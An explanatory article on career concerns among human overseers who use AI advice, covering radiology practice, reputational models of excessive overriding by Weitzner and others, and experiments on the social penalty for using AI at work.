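# Career concerns and the incentives of human overseers who rely on AI advice

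## The setting: a human decides, an AI advises, an evaluator judges

Radiologists, judges and hiring managers now often make decisions with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which they can usually follow or reject. Their careers depend partly on how able they seem to employers, voters, courts or patients, and how they respond to the AI can affect that impression. Someone who wants to look competent may therefore pick an answer other than the one most likely to be right. Economists analyse this problem with models of career concerns, which predate modern AI.

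The *overseer* is the person who sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision. The *evaluator* is whoever judges the overseer and affects their future. An *override* is a final decision that goes against the AI's recommendation.

### A radiologist and her department head

Radiologists read chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a large academic health system that introduced an AI tool for this task at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The software analyses each scan and returns a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a preview image and a heat map over the suspicious region. If it is no, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The radiologist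 then makes the final diagnosis and writes and signs the report.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues linked signed reports to the software's output to measure how often each radiologist disagreed with the AI. On average, radiologists confirmed 84% of the embolisms that the AI flagged and agreed with 97% of its negative results, but some rejected half of the flags and others almost none. A department head with the same records could calculate each radiologist's rate for a staff review.

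At a session of a European radiology congress in March 2026, some attendees worried that a hospital could use a recorded disagreement with the AI against them (Carey 2026, *ECR*). Hugh Harvey, a radiologist on the panel, answered that trends matter more than single cases. He said that if a whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is at fault, but if one radiologist is always the only one who disagrees, "maybe you have a problem with that radiologist".

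The tools an evaluator would need already exist, though they were built for another purpose. The American College of Radiology (2026), the profession's main body in the United States, runs a registry named Assess-AI that measures how often AI results match radiologists' reports. Its stated purpose is to monitor the AI. But the College's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) also explains that when mismatches rise, a site can extract the cases, match them back to physician identifiers inside its own firewall, and look for the cause. The matching lets the site see whose reports they were.

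A recorded mismatch between the AI and the human doesn't necessarily mean that the human considered the advice and rejected it. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a system that triggered a manual review when the AI reported a finding, the radiologist did not, and nobody had opened the AI's output. Out of more than 111,000 CT studies, 46 triggered a review, and 26 of those reviews found a diagnosis that the radiologist had missed. None of the 46 was a considered rejection, because the radiologist had not looked at the advice. A department head who only counted mismatches would not distinguish these cases from deliberate disagreement.

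### Career concerns and reputation

*Career concerns* are the incentive to act so that others think highly of one's ability, because pay, promotion or tenure depends on their opinion. Bengt Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) gives a classic model. In the model, a person's ability becomes known only gradually, through performance, and no contract ties pay to results. The employer sets each period's wage according to the output it expects, which depends on how able the person seems. Performance today therefore affects later wages, a link Holmstrom calls an "implicit contract".

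Career concerns arise because ability is hard to observe and future pay depends on beliefs about it. If a hospital could measure diagnostic skill directly, a radiologist would gain nothing by managing impressions. Bonuses for good results do not necessarily remove the incentive to manage impressions. Prat (2004) models experts who act on behalf of someone else in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, and cites earlier work in which strong career concerns survive alongside performance pay. The theory does require that there be no long-term contracts, so that the evaluator can still revise the wage or replace the expert later.

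An overseer's *reputation* is the evaluator's current probability that the overseer is highly skilled. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, governs how it moves. Suppose that a department head starts out thinking a new radiologist is equally likely to be skilled or less skilled, so that the reputation is 0.5. Skilled radiologists are right 90% of the time and less skilled ones 60%. After a correct call, the reputation becomes

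(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

After a wrong call it becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

A mistake lowers a radiologist's reputation three times as much as a success raises it, because skilled radiologists seldom err. Each correct call multiplies the odds that she is skilled by 1.5 and each wrong call divides them by 4, so she needs four correct calls to make up for one error.

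*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents the same arithmetic in general form, in a model of a worker who makes a forecast for a manager. It begins with a benchmark without an algorithm. The manager sees the forecast and later the outcome, and the worker wants the highest possible reputation, which also means the highest next wage if wages rise in proportion to reputation. With the numbers above, a less skilled worker who reports what they think has an expected reputation of 0.44 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2). Reporting the opposite would lower it to 0.36. The worker therefore does best by trying to be right, which is also what the manager wants.

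### A second clue

When an AI recommendation is on the record, the evaluator still learns from whether the decision was correct, and also from whether the human followed or overrode the AI. The evaluator can interpret that choice before or after the outcome is known.

How an override affects a reputation depends on whether the evaluator thinks skilled or less skilled people override more often. Suppose the department head believes that skilled radiologists override 20% of recommendations and less skilled ones 10%. Learning only that a radiologist overrode the AI then raises her reputation from 0.5 to 0.67, while learning only that she followed it lowers it slightly, to 0.47. If the department head believes the reverse, an override lowers her reputation to 0.33 and following the AI raises it to 0.53. Both beliefs are easy to find in practice. Harvey's remark treats constant lone dissent as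 a possible sign of trouble. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, describes the opposite suspicion: when a radiologist rarely departs from the AI's diagnosis, or a judge rarely overrides the risk scores, supervisors or court administrators attribute this to limited effort, skill or judgment.

People have always taken advice at work, but one difference with AI is that its recommendations leave what Almog calls a "durable and auditable trace", whereas a colleague's suggestion in a meeting is hard to verify afterwards. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) describe another difference in *Attribution and Persuasion*. Employers generally took skilful use of a spreadsheet as a sign of a more effective worker. But an AI that diagnoses or predicts makes the central judgment itself, so a professional who defers to it whenever they disagree may appear less expert, or redundant.

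### Efficient use, equilibrium and pooling

The standard for judging whether reputation distorts a decision is *efficient use of advice*, which means choosing whichever answer, the overseer's own or the AI's, is more likely to be correct given what the overseer knows. Under Almog's rule, an overseer who disagrees with the AI should switch to its answer if the AI's accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own answer. If the AI is right 85% of the time, an overseer who is 70% sure should switch and one who is 95% sure should not.

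The efficient choice therefore differs between overseers. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the overseer's. When the AI disagrees with a less skilled overseer, who is right 60% of the time, the AI is correct two times out of three. When it disagrees with a skilled overseer, who is right 90% of the time, the overseer is correct three times out of four. A wide spread in override rates, like the one among the embolism radiologists, does not prove that anyone is using the advice badly. The definition also treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital may well prefer a false alarm to a missed clot, and would then require less evidence for a positive diagnosis.

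The discussion above assumed what the department head believes about who overrides, but those beliefs cannot stay arbitrary for long. If overriding improves a radiologist's reputation, less skilled radiologists have a reason to override more often, which would make the belief that they seldom do so false. In an *equilibrium*, overseers do the best they can for themselves given how the evaluator will interpret their acts, and the evaluator interprets those acts correctly given how overseers actually behave. Weitzner, Prat, and Li and colleagues all use a version called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the evaluator applies Bayes' rule to every act that overseers sometimes take.

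Bayes' rule doesn't determine what an evaluator should infer from an act that nobody ever takes. If every radiologist always follows the AI, the department head has no experience from which to interpret an override, so the modeller has to supply an assumption. Li and colleagues assume that if an overseer departs in any way from what a skilled overseer would efficiently do, the evaluator concludes that the overseer is less skilled. They justify this by giving overseers a slight concern for accuracy and then letting it shrink towards zero. The assumption matters because fear of how the evaluator would interpret an unprecedented act can keep every overseer from trying it.

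*Pooling* is a situation in which skilled and less skilled overseers act alike, so that the act reveals nothing about skill. The reputation then stays where it was. If all radiologists follow the AI on every scan, the outcomes are no help either: each radiologist is right exactly as often as the AI, whatever her own ability, and a reputation of 0.5 remains 0.5 after a correct call or a wrong one. Pooling can be good or bad for accuracy, depending on the act that everyone settles on. (Prat uses the word a little differently, for an expert who takes the same action whatever their private information suggests.)

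### What the evaluator can observe

Settings differ in how much of the process the evaluator sees, and results from one setting may not hold in another. Prat distinguishes between seeing an expert's action and seeing its consequence. For example, an investor may know a fund's return without knowing which shares the manager bought. An AI adviser adds more information that the evaluator may or may not see.

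The evaluator may or may not see the AI's advice. A department head may have access to the software's output, while a patient may learn only that an AI was used. Li and colleagues note that Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose this to their patients. If only the overseer sees the recommendation, following it carries no stigma because nobody else can tell whether the overseer did so.

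*The AI's reasons* may be visible too. Li and colleagues call an AI "interpretable" if it shows the features it found and how it weighted them, and "uninterpretable" if it shows only its recommendation. Real systems can fall in between. The heat map in the embolism software marks where the suspected clot is, but a radiologist could see the marked spot without knowing how much weight the AI gave it.

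Hospital records hold the final report but not *the overseer's first opinion*, so a report that matches the AI could come from a radiologist who agreed all along or from one who changed her mind. To remove this ambiguity, Almog ran a field experiment in which 450 freelance workers sorted blurred images into categories. They had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and could switch only if the two differed. This let him measure *AI reliance*, how often a worker changed an initial answer to match the recommendation. A personnel specialist then scored the workers, and the scores influenced who got a second job at double the pay.

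Finally, the evaluator may or may not learn *the outcome*. Almog's images had known labels, so every answer could be marked right or wrong. In medicine, the correct answer can remain unknown for a long time. Of the 35,896 patients in the embolism study whose first scan was read with AI, only 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. Weitzner's model assumes the outcome always becomes known, which is more realistic for sales forecasts than for many diagnoses.

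| Setting | AI's advice | AI's reasons | First opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzner's model | Seen | Not seen | Not seen | Seen |
| Li and colleagues, interpretable AI | Seen | Seen | Seen | Not seen |
| Li and colleagues, uninterpretable AI | Seen | Not seen | Seen | Not seen |
| Almog's experiment, reliance private | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Share of correct answers |
| Almog's experiment, reliance visible | Only how often the worker switched to it | Not seen | Only how often the worker abandoned it | Share of correct answers |

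Settings also differ in whether overseers know their own skill. In the models of Weitzner and of Li and colleagues they do, so a less skilled overseer knows that the AI is the better judge and has a lack of skill to hide. Prat's expert is as uncertain about their own ability as the evaluator is, and can only consider what an able person would probably do. Most working radiologists presumably have a rough idea of how good they are, though they may overestimate themselves. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gained little from AI assistance because they overestimated their own accuracy. Such overseers would override the AI too often even if nobody were judging them.

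## Why an overseer overrides advice better than their own judgment

In Weitzner's model, overseers override an AI too often even though they don't overestimate their own ability. The less skilled overseer knows how much better the AI is at forecasting, but still overrides it in many disagreements because the manager could easily spot someone who always deferred to it.

### The forecaster and her manager

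One of Weitzner's examples is an employee in a company's treasury department. Suppose she has to predict whether cash flow will rise or fall next quarter, and both are equally likely beforehand. Other people in the company have built an AI that also predicts this but gives no reasons. She and her manager both see its answer, and then she commits to a forecast. After the quarter ends, the manager uses the AI's advice, her forecast and the result to revise the probability that she is skilled.

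The forecaster is equally likely to be skilled or less skilled, and only she knows which. The central assumption is that the AI is more accurate than a less skilled forecaster but less accurate than a skilled one. In the example below, skilled forecasters are again right 90% of the time, the AI 75% and less skilled forecasters 60%, with independent errors. Efficient use then means that skilled forecasters always report their own view and less skilled ones always report the AI's.

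The forecaster cares only about her reputation, and either forecast is free to make. The model therefore differs from the best-known theory of signalling in economics, in which people prove their ability by doing something expensive, such as taking a degree. Because overriding an AI is free, it can be evidence of skill only because skilled people have better grounds for trusting their own view.

Without the AI, the forecaster does best by being honest, because skilled and less skilled people predict a rise equally often and the manager can judge only by whether the prediction was right. Write H for the accuracy of skilled forecasters, L for that of less skilled ones and x for the accuracy of the person deciding. Reporting her own view rather than its opposite then raises her expected reputation by

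(H − L)(2x − 1) / ((2 − H − L)(H + L)).

This is positive whenever she does better than a coin toss. In the example, it is 0.08 for a less skilled forecaster and 0.32 for a skilled one.

### Why efficient use breaks down

Now suppose the AI is in place and the manager expects everyone to use it efficiently. Only skilled forecasters would then override it, so an override would prove that the forecaster was skilled, and her reputation would rise to 1 even if the override turned out to be wrong. Following the AI would leave her with a reputation of 0.47 if it was right and 0.09 if it was wrong. Every forecaster would therefore want to override, including a skilled one whose own view matched the AI's, so the manager's expectation would be false. The proof doesn't depend on these numbers, because a follower's reputation always stays below 1 as long as some followers are less skilled.

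The manager would also be wrong to expect less skilled forecasters never to give way to the AI. If they never did, whether a forecast matched the AI's advice would add no information beyond the forecast's accuracy, and the manager would go back to judging by accuracy alone. A less skilled forecaster who disagreed with the AI would then be better off following it, since it is right two times out of three. Her expected reputation would be 0.47 if she followed it and 0.33 if she did not.

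The equilibrium lies in between. Let q be the probability that a less skilled forecaster follows the AI when she disagrees with it. The manager's conclusions depend on q. If an override proves right, the AI was wrong. A skilled forecaster would have held the correct view with probability 0.9 and reported it, while a less skilled one would have held it with probability 0.6 and reported it with probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule then gives the forecaster a reputation of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6(1 − q)). The other three cases work the same way.

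| | q = 0 | q = 0.34 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation after overriding, right | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Reputation after overriding, wrong | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Reputation after following, right | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Reputation after following, wrong | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Less skilled forecaster who disagrees: expected reputation if she overrides | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| The same forecaster: expected reputation if she follows | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

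A less skilled forecaster will sometimes follow and sometimes override only if both give her the same expected reputation. With the AI right two times out of three when she disagrees with it, the condition is

(2/3) × 0.9/(1.5 + 0.4q) + (1/3) × 0.1/(0.5 + 0.6q) = (1/3) × 0.9/(1.5 − 0.6q) + (2/3) × 0.1/(0.5 − 0.4q).

As q rises, the left side (the value of following) falls and the right side (the value of overriding) rises. They are equal only at q ≈ 0.34, so when the less skilled forecaster disagrees with the AI, she overrides it about two out of three times, even though she knows it is better than she is.

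She never overrides when her own view matches the AI's, because she would then be too likely to be wrong. A skilled forecaster who disagrees with the AI clearly prefers to override, since she expects 0.59 from overriding and 0.24 from following. Weitzner proves that this is the only equilibrium in which the manager always thinks better of a forecaster for being right. There are also pooling equilibria, such as one where every forecaster repeats the AI's answer regardless of their own view.

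A less skilled forecaster's choice between following and overriding can look random to her manager without her choosing at random. Suppose the quality of her information varies a little from case to case. She then overrides when it is above some threshold and follows when it is below. A manager who cannot see the quality in each case faces the same odds as if the forecaster had tossed a weighted coin.

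In this equilibrium, skilled forecasters disagree with the AI in 30% of cases and override it every time they disagree. Less skilled forecasters disagree in 45% of cases and override it in about two-thirds of those, which is just under 30% of all cases. A manager who only counted overrides could hardly tell the two groups apart. The manager would also need to see how the overrides turn out, because skilled forecasters are right in three-quarters of theirs and less skilled ones in a third.

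A forecaster who makes the same mistake as the AI has a reputation of 0.14 afterward, compared with 0.27 if she is wrong when the AI is right. The AI's mistake does not excuse hers, because a shared mistake is stronger evidence of low skill. A skilled forecaster repeats the AI's mistake only when her own view was also wrong, which is rare, while a less skilled one may also repeat it by deferring to the AI.

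### The loss of accuracy

Without the AI, skilled forecasters are right 90% of the time and less skilled ones 60%, so the average is halfway between, at 75%. The AI alone is also right 75% of the time. Efficient use would raise the average to 82.5%, because skilled forecasters would rely on their own judgment and less skilled ones would follow the AI. In equilibrium, less skilled forecasters reach only about 65% and the average is 77.5%, so the company gains 2.5 of a possible 7.5 percentage points.

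That is a third of the possible gain, and q is also about a third. The share of the gain that the company realises always equals q, because the AI improves a forecast only when a less skilled forecaster defers to it.

When skill differences are small, overriding eliminates almost all of the accuracy gain from AI advice. Weitzner works through a case in which skilled forecasters are right 62% of the time, less skilled ones 55% and the AI 60%. The condition then gives q ≈ 0.015, so less skilled forecasters override the AI in nearly every disagreement. They lose little by doing so because the AI is only slightly better than they are. Overall accuracy is 58.5%, the same to one decimal place as with no AI. The AI alone would achieve 60%, and efficient use of its advice would achieve 61%.

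A forecaster who has seen the AI's answer can therefore do worse than the AI, with everyone acting rationally. This can only happen when forecasters are on average less accurate than the AI. (The proposition that states this prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

The even split between skilled and less skilled people makes the outcome look better than it would if fewer were skilled. To support the assumption that some people beat the AI, Weitzner cites research in which 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm in bail decisions. If only 10% of the forecasters in the main example were skilled, q would fall slightly, to 0.29, but accuracy would drop to about 67%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 76.5% with efficient use of its advice. Most of the overrides would come from people who should have followed the advice.

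### Why a less accurate AI is overridden more

Weitzner also proves that q rises with the AI's accuracy. It may seem obvious that people follow a worse adviser less often, but efficient use would not change at all here. As long as the AI is better than the less skilled forecaster, she should always follow it, whether it is right 65% or 85% of the time. With forecasters at 90% and 60% as before, the equilibrium looks like this:

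| Accuracy of the AI alone | q | Forecasters with the AI | Efficient use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.11 | 75.3% | 77.5% |
| 75% | 0.34 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| 85% | 0.54 | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The main reason is that a worse AI makes an override less risky. A less skilled forecaster who disagrees with the AI has a 45% chance of being right if the AI is 65% accurate, but only a 21% chance if it is 85% accurate. Weitzner also describes a second effect, in which skilled forecasters disagree more often with a worse AI, so overrides become more common among them and therefore more impressive. This effect is harder to find in the algebra, because the manager judges after seeing the result, and none of the four reputations in the earlier table depends on the AI's accuracy once q is given. The AI's accuracy affects the condition only through the forecaster's own chance of being right.

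In this model, a better AI always improves the final forecasts, but at 85%, the AI alone does better than forecasters who use it.

### Wages and adoption

To draw conclusions about the labour market, Weitzner assumes that pay rises with how much a person adds to the AI's accuracy, but does not model how companies set wages. In the main example, a forecaster adds 2.5 points on average, compared with 7.5 under efficient use, so her pay should be lower. In the case with small skill differences, she lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. A company that also has to train her might prefer not to hire anyone.

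Weitzner also argues that when people override an AI for the sake of their reputation, their wages depend less on its accuracy. A more accurate AI makes the human less necessary, but it also leads less skilled people to follow it more, which restores part of their contribution. Weitzner concludes that, compared with efficient use, wages should respond mainly to the arrival of an AI and less to its later improvements.

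The effect is real, but the comparison with efficient use does not hold in general. In the table above, raising the AI's accuracy from 65% to 85% cuts the human contribution under efficient use from 12.5 points to 2.5, a fall of 10. In equilibrium, the contribution falls by 13.5 points, from 10.3 to minus 3.2. When the less skilled forecaster ignores an AI that is no better than she is, no accuracy is lost. The loss grows as the AI improves, and in this example it begins to shrink only when the AI is nearly as accurate as the skilled forecasters. So over most of the range of AI accuracy, wages tied to the human contribution would fall faster in equilibrium than under efficient use.

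The argument about adoption is more robust. To a company that already employs forecasters, the AI is worth q times half the accuracy gap between it and a less skilled forecaster, because half of the forecasters are less skilled. In the main example this is 2.5 points of accuracy. If the software cost the equivalent of 5 points, the company would be right not to buy it, although it would have been well worth the price if used efficiently. When skill differences are small, the AI adds less than 0.05 points.

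Weitzner expects that, as a result, companies will either adopt AI more slowly or do without humans in more tasks than they otherwise would. Which happens presumably depends on whether a person has to make the decision. A company can let software forecast its cash flow, but a hospital that needs a doctor's signature on every report cannot replace the doctor.

### An older result

The mathematics would be the same if the adviser were not an AI. Once the forecaster and her manager have both seen an AI with 75% accuracy predict a rise, they both put the chance of a rise at 75%. Any other public source that led them to the same estimate would have the same effect. Weitzner acknowledges that the model applies to all public information, and argues that AI is an especially relevant case because it is often more accurate than people and several parties can see its output.

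Levy (2000), in *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, showed that decision-makers who care about their reputation may contradict their advisers too often, even when they aren't competing for a prize or a post. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, extended this result to any kind of public information and called the behaviour "anti-herding". Some of these decision-makers refuse to consult anyone, even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome distort their recommendations because they expect to be contradicted.

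The equilibrium has a close precedent. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who reports on a yes-or-no question about which there is already a common opinion. If experts know their own skill and the common opinion is more accurate than the less skilled ones, skilled experts always report what they see. Less skilled experts whose information contradicts the common opinion sometimes report it and sometimes hide it. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved this in *Information aggregation in debate* (2001). Weitzner replaces the common opinion with an AI and works out the effects on accuracy, wages and adoption. The logic is more credible because it was already known in other settings, but it also gives no reason to expect people to treat an AI differently from, say, a published consensus forecast.

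### Relaxing the assumptions

Real forecasts are rarely a plain yes or no. Weitzner suggests that if people have finer information and can report any number, the distance between their forecast and the AI's plays the role of the override, because skilled people are confident enough to move further from the AI's forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a model of this kind, again with a common opinion in place of the AI. Suppose everyone expects sales to grow by 2% and an expert's own information points to 6%. The expert might sensibly report 5% if that information is precise and 3% if it is vague. An evaluator who took such reports at face value would take a larger distance from 2% as a sign of skill, so every expert would want to exaggerate.

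A rational evaluator expects this exaggeration and discounts the reports. In the equilibria that Ottaviani and Sørensen construct, the expert can credibly convey only coarse information, such as whether growth will be above or below 2%. They conclude that the bias then cannot run in the same direction for every expert, and in their examples the more able experts more often end up too close to the common opinion. They also note that the exaggeration survives in equilibrium in earlier work by Prendergast and Stole, because there the expert makes the decision rather than just reporting. An overseer who makes the final decision is closer to that case. Still, it is less certain that overseers will stray too far from the AI on graded forecasts than that they will override it too often on yes-or-no ones. When the answer is a choice among categories but confidence is graded, as in Almog's model,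 a penalty on visible reliance produces overrides only when the overseer's confidence is just below the AI's accuracy.

The problem also depends on how often the overseer decides. Weitzner limits the model to decisions that are important and not too frequent, since otherwise the manager soon finds out who is skilled. In the example, if both kinds of forecaster kept behaving as they do in the single decision, twenty forecasts with known results would typically move a skilled forecaster's odds from even to more than 50 to 1. At one forecast a quarter, this takes five years, long enough for a career to depend on it. A radiologist can read twenty scans in a day, but the hospital may never learn the correct answer for most of them, so frequent decisions don't by themselves remove the problem.

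*Will truth out?* (Klein and Mylovanov, 2017) gives formal support for the idea that time helps. It shows that an adviser's incentive to misreport disappears if the adviser is patient enough, the horizon is long enough and competent advisers are good enough. But this adviser is tempted to agree too much with common opinion, so the result applies to excessive overriding only by analogy.

The direction of the bias depends most on the assumption that overseers know their own skill. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) finds that managers with no private knowledge of their ability follow the herd, and that managers with enough of it go against the herd more than is efficient. In the yes-or-no model of Ottaviani and Sørensen, an expert who is unsure of their own skill reports honestly only if the common opinion is no more accurate than the average expert. In the forecasting example,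 the average forecaster is 75% accurate, the same as the AI. If the AI were 80% accurate, forecasters who did not know their own skill would no longer report honest disagreement, while those who did know it would still override too much. With the same AI and the same manager, a newly qualified overseer might therefore defer too much and an experienced one override too much.

### An AI that beats every overseer

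Weitzner rules out an AI that is more accurate than skilled people, reasoning that the company would then not need human information. But this case matters most in many tasks. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the forecasters are as before, all of them should follow it, whether or not they are skilled.

The equilibrium with too many overrides still exists when the AI is 95% accurate, and the same calculation as before gives q ≈ 0.69. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that their equilibrium holds however accurate the common opinion becomes. Skilled forecasters still override in every disagreement, although they are now right in only 32% of them. Because the manager expects skilled forecasters to override, a failed override leaves a reputation of 0.45, not far below the 0.51 for following the AI when it is right, and a successful one brings 0.83. Accuracy is 87%, against 95% for the AI alone.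 Most of the loss comes from less skilled forecasters, but skilled ones now contribute to it too.

The proof that efficient use is impossible no longer holds, because it assumed that skilled forecasters, and only they, had a good reason to override. When nobody has a good reason, efficient use means that everyone follows the AI, so there are no overrides to prove anyone's skill. If the manager would take an unexpected override as a sign of poor judgment, nobody gains by trying one, and accuracy stays at 95%. Efficient use and wasteful overriding are both equilibria, and the theory alone cannot determine which will occur. That depends on what managers have come to expect of a good forecaster, and expectations formed when the best forecasters did beat the software could persist now that they don't.

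If the AI forecasts better than anyone, human forecasting skill has no value in that task, and the reward for appearing to have it should eventually shrink. The reward may persist where the same skill is useful in work that the AI cannot do. Some overrides can also be justified even when the AI is more accurate on average, because the overseer may have seen something decisive in a particular case. The model excludes this possibility because a forecaster in it is equally confident every time.

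### Wanting the AI to be wrong

Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, also find inefficient overrides, but in a model with no evaluator and no hidden skill. They assume that the decision-maker wants to be right but also, whatever the final decision and the truth, prefers the AI to have been wrong. The AI's error proves the person's superiority if the decision was right, and lets the two share the blame if it was wrong. In support, they cite evidence that tennis umpires suffer when technology overrules them.

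The payoff is therefore highest for being right alone, followed by being right together, wrong together and wrong alone. Behaviour depends on one ratio, the gain from being right alone rather than wrong together divided by the gain from being right together rather than wrong alone. When the ratio equals 1, the wish to be superior and the fear of being blamed alone cancel out, and the person maximises accuracy. They override too often when it is above 1, because the wish to be superior dominates, and too rarely when it is below 1, because the fear of blame dominates.

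In this model, one of the two answers is more common, say 60% to 40%. Depending on their own accuracy and the AI's, the decision-maker does best by always using their own judgment, always following the AI, or using a mixture that Lagziel and Tsodikovich call "guided". A guided decision-maker uses their own judgment unless it points to the rarer answer and the AI points to the more common one, in which case they follow the AI.

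Switching between these strategies can reduce accuracy when the person or the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the ratio is 2, as it would be if the person earned 3 points for being right alone, earned 1 point for being right together with the AI, and lost 1 point for any error. A person who is right slightly less than 75% of the time uses the guided strategy, and the final decision is correct 81% of the time. Once the person's accuracy passes 75%, they stop deferring to the AI, and the final decision is correct only 75% of the time. At that threshold, they override the AI with an answer that has only a one in three chance of being correct, because the reward for being right alone makes up for the risk.

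The reverse happens when the person is right 80% of the time and the ratio is one half. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, the person stops using their own judgment, and the accuracy of the decisions again falls from 81% to 75%. Decisions can also be more accurate when the less accurate party makes them. With a ratio of 2, a person who is right 74% of the time, advised by an AI that is right 80% of the time, decides correctly 80.6% of the time. If the two accuracies are swapped, the person ignores the AI and stays at 80%.

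The two models agree more than their assumptions suggest. In the forecasting example, the equilibrium reputations can be used as the payoffs: 0.69 when only the overseer is right, 0.55 when the overseer and the AI are both right, 0.14 when both are wrong and 0.27 when only the overseer is wrong. The ratio is then (0.69 − 0.14) / (0.55 − 0.27), or about 2. Concern for reputation alone therefore produces as strong a preference for overriding as Lagziel and Tsodikovich assume in their illustration. It does not reproduce their idea of shared blame, because the overseer's reputation is lowest when both are wrong.

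A better AI can lower the accuracy of final decisions in Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model but never in Weitzner's. If the manager could no longer see the AI's advice, Weitzner's less skilled forecaster would start to follow it, because she would then be judged only on her accuracy, but someone who enjoys being right when the AI is wrong would keep overriding it.

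## What happens when reliance on AI is visible to an evaluator

Overriding an AI can help someone's reputation only if evaluators think less of people who defer to it. In Weitzner's model, evaluators do think less of them, because less skilled people defer more. Some experiments have tested this by asking observers to rate people who use AI. Others have measured whether workers take an AI's advice less often when an evaluator can see how often they take it.

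### How observers judge people who use AI

Computer programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors are decades old. Early studies, including Arkes et al. (2007) and Shaffer et al. (2013), suggested that people thought doctors who used these programs were less competent and professional than doctors who relied on their own judgment. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, got a more favourable result. They asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a family doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consulted a program that recommended a test to rule out a serious disease, then either followed the recommendation or did not. When the test was non-invasive, respondents were about 20 points more satisfied, on a 100-point scale, with a doctor who followed the recommendation than with one who did not.

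The two results are compatible. The early studies compared doctors who used a program with doctors who did not, whereas the doctor in the British study used one in every version. A patient may think less of a doctor for needing the program and still want the doctor to follow its advice once it has mentioned a serious disease. The program in the British study also recommended the cautious option, so some respondents may simply have wanted the test.

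Office workers expect a social penalty for using AI, and observers do impose one. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, more replaceable, less diligent and less competent. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

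In the second experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster by the same team, explains the penalty by arguing that AI reduces the ability and effort needed for a good result, so the result is weaker evidence of either. But a colleague's help also weakens that evidence, so the extra penalty for AI seems to require a further belief, such as that less able or less diligent people turn to AI more often.

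In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then played hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well their candidate performed, which gave them a reason to be accurate. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails.

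The largest effect comes from medicine. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins in August and September 2024. Each read one of three versions of a story in which a physician recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The versions differed only in the physician's use of generative AI.

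| How the physician used generative AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Patient's experience (1–5 stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| As the main decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |

Using AI as the main tool lowered the skill rating by about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect for a survey experiment. Using it only for verification removed a little over half of that penalty. Yang and colleagues point out that patients often cannot judge a physician's quality and depend on referrals from other clinicians, so physicians can lose work if their peers think poorly of them.

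Part of the drop may reflect distrust of the recommendation itself. The skill score averages two closely correlated ratings, one of the physician's management skills and one of how appropriate the recommendation was. The clinicians apparently thought less of the same prescription when an AI had helped to choose it. Yet they rated generative AI's potential to help make the assessment accurate at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and rated a version customised for their own hospital at 4.96. The participants were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, and the story covered a single routine decision.

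Software engineers imposed a smaller penalty in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,026 of them reviewed identical code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was more severe for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by gender or age. People also criticise AI use far less for practical tasks such as coding than for social ones, according to *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, the University of Kent's summary of research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett.

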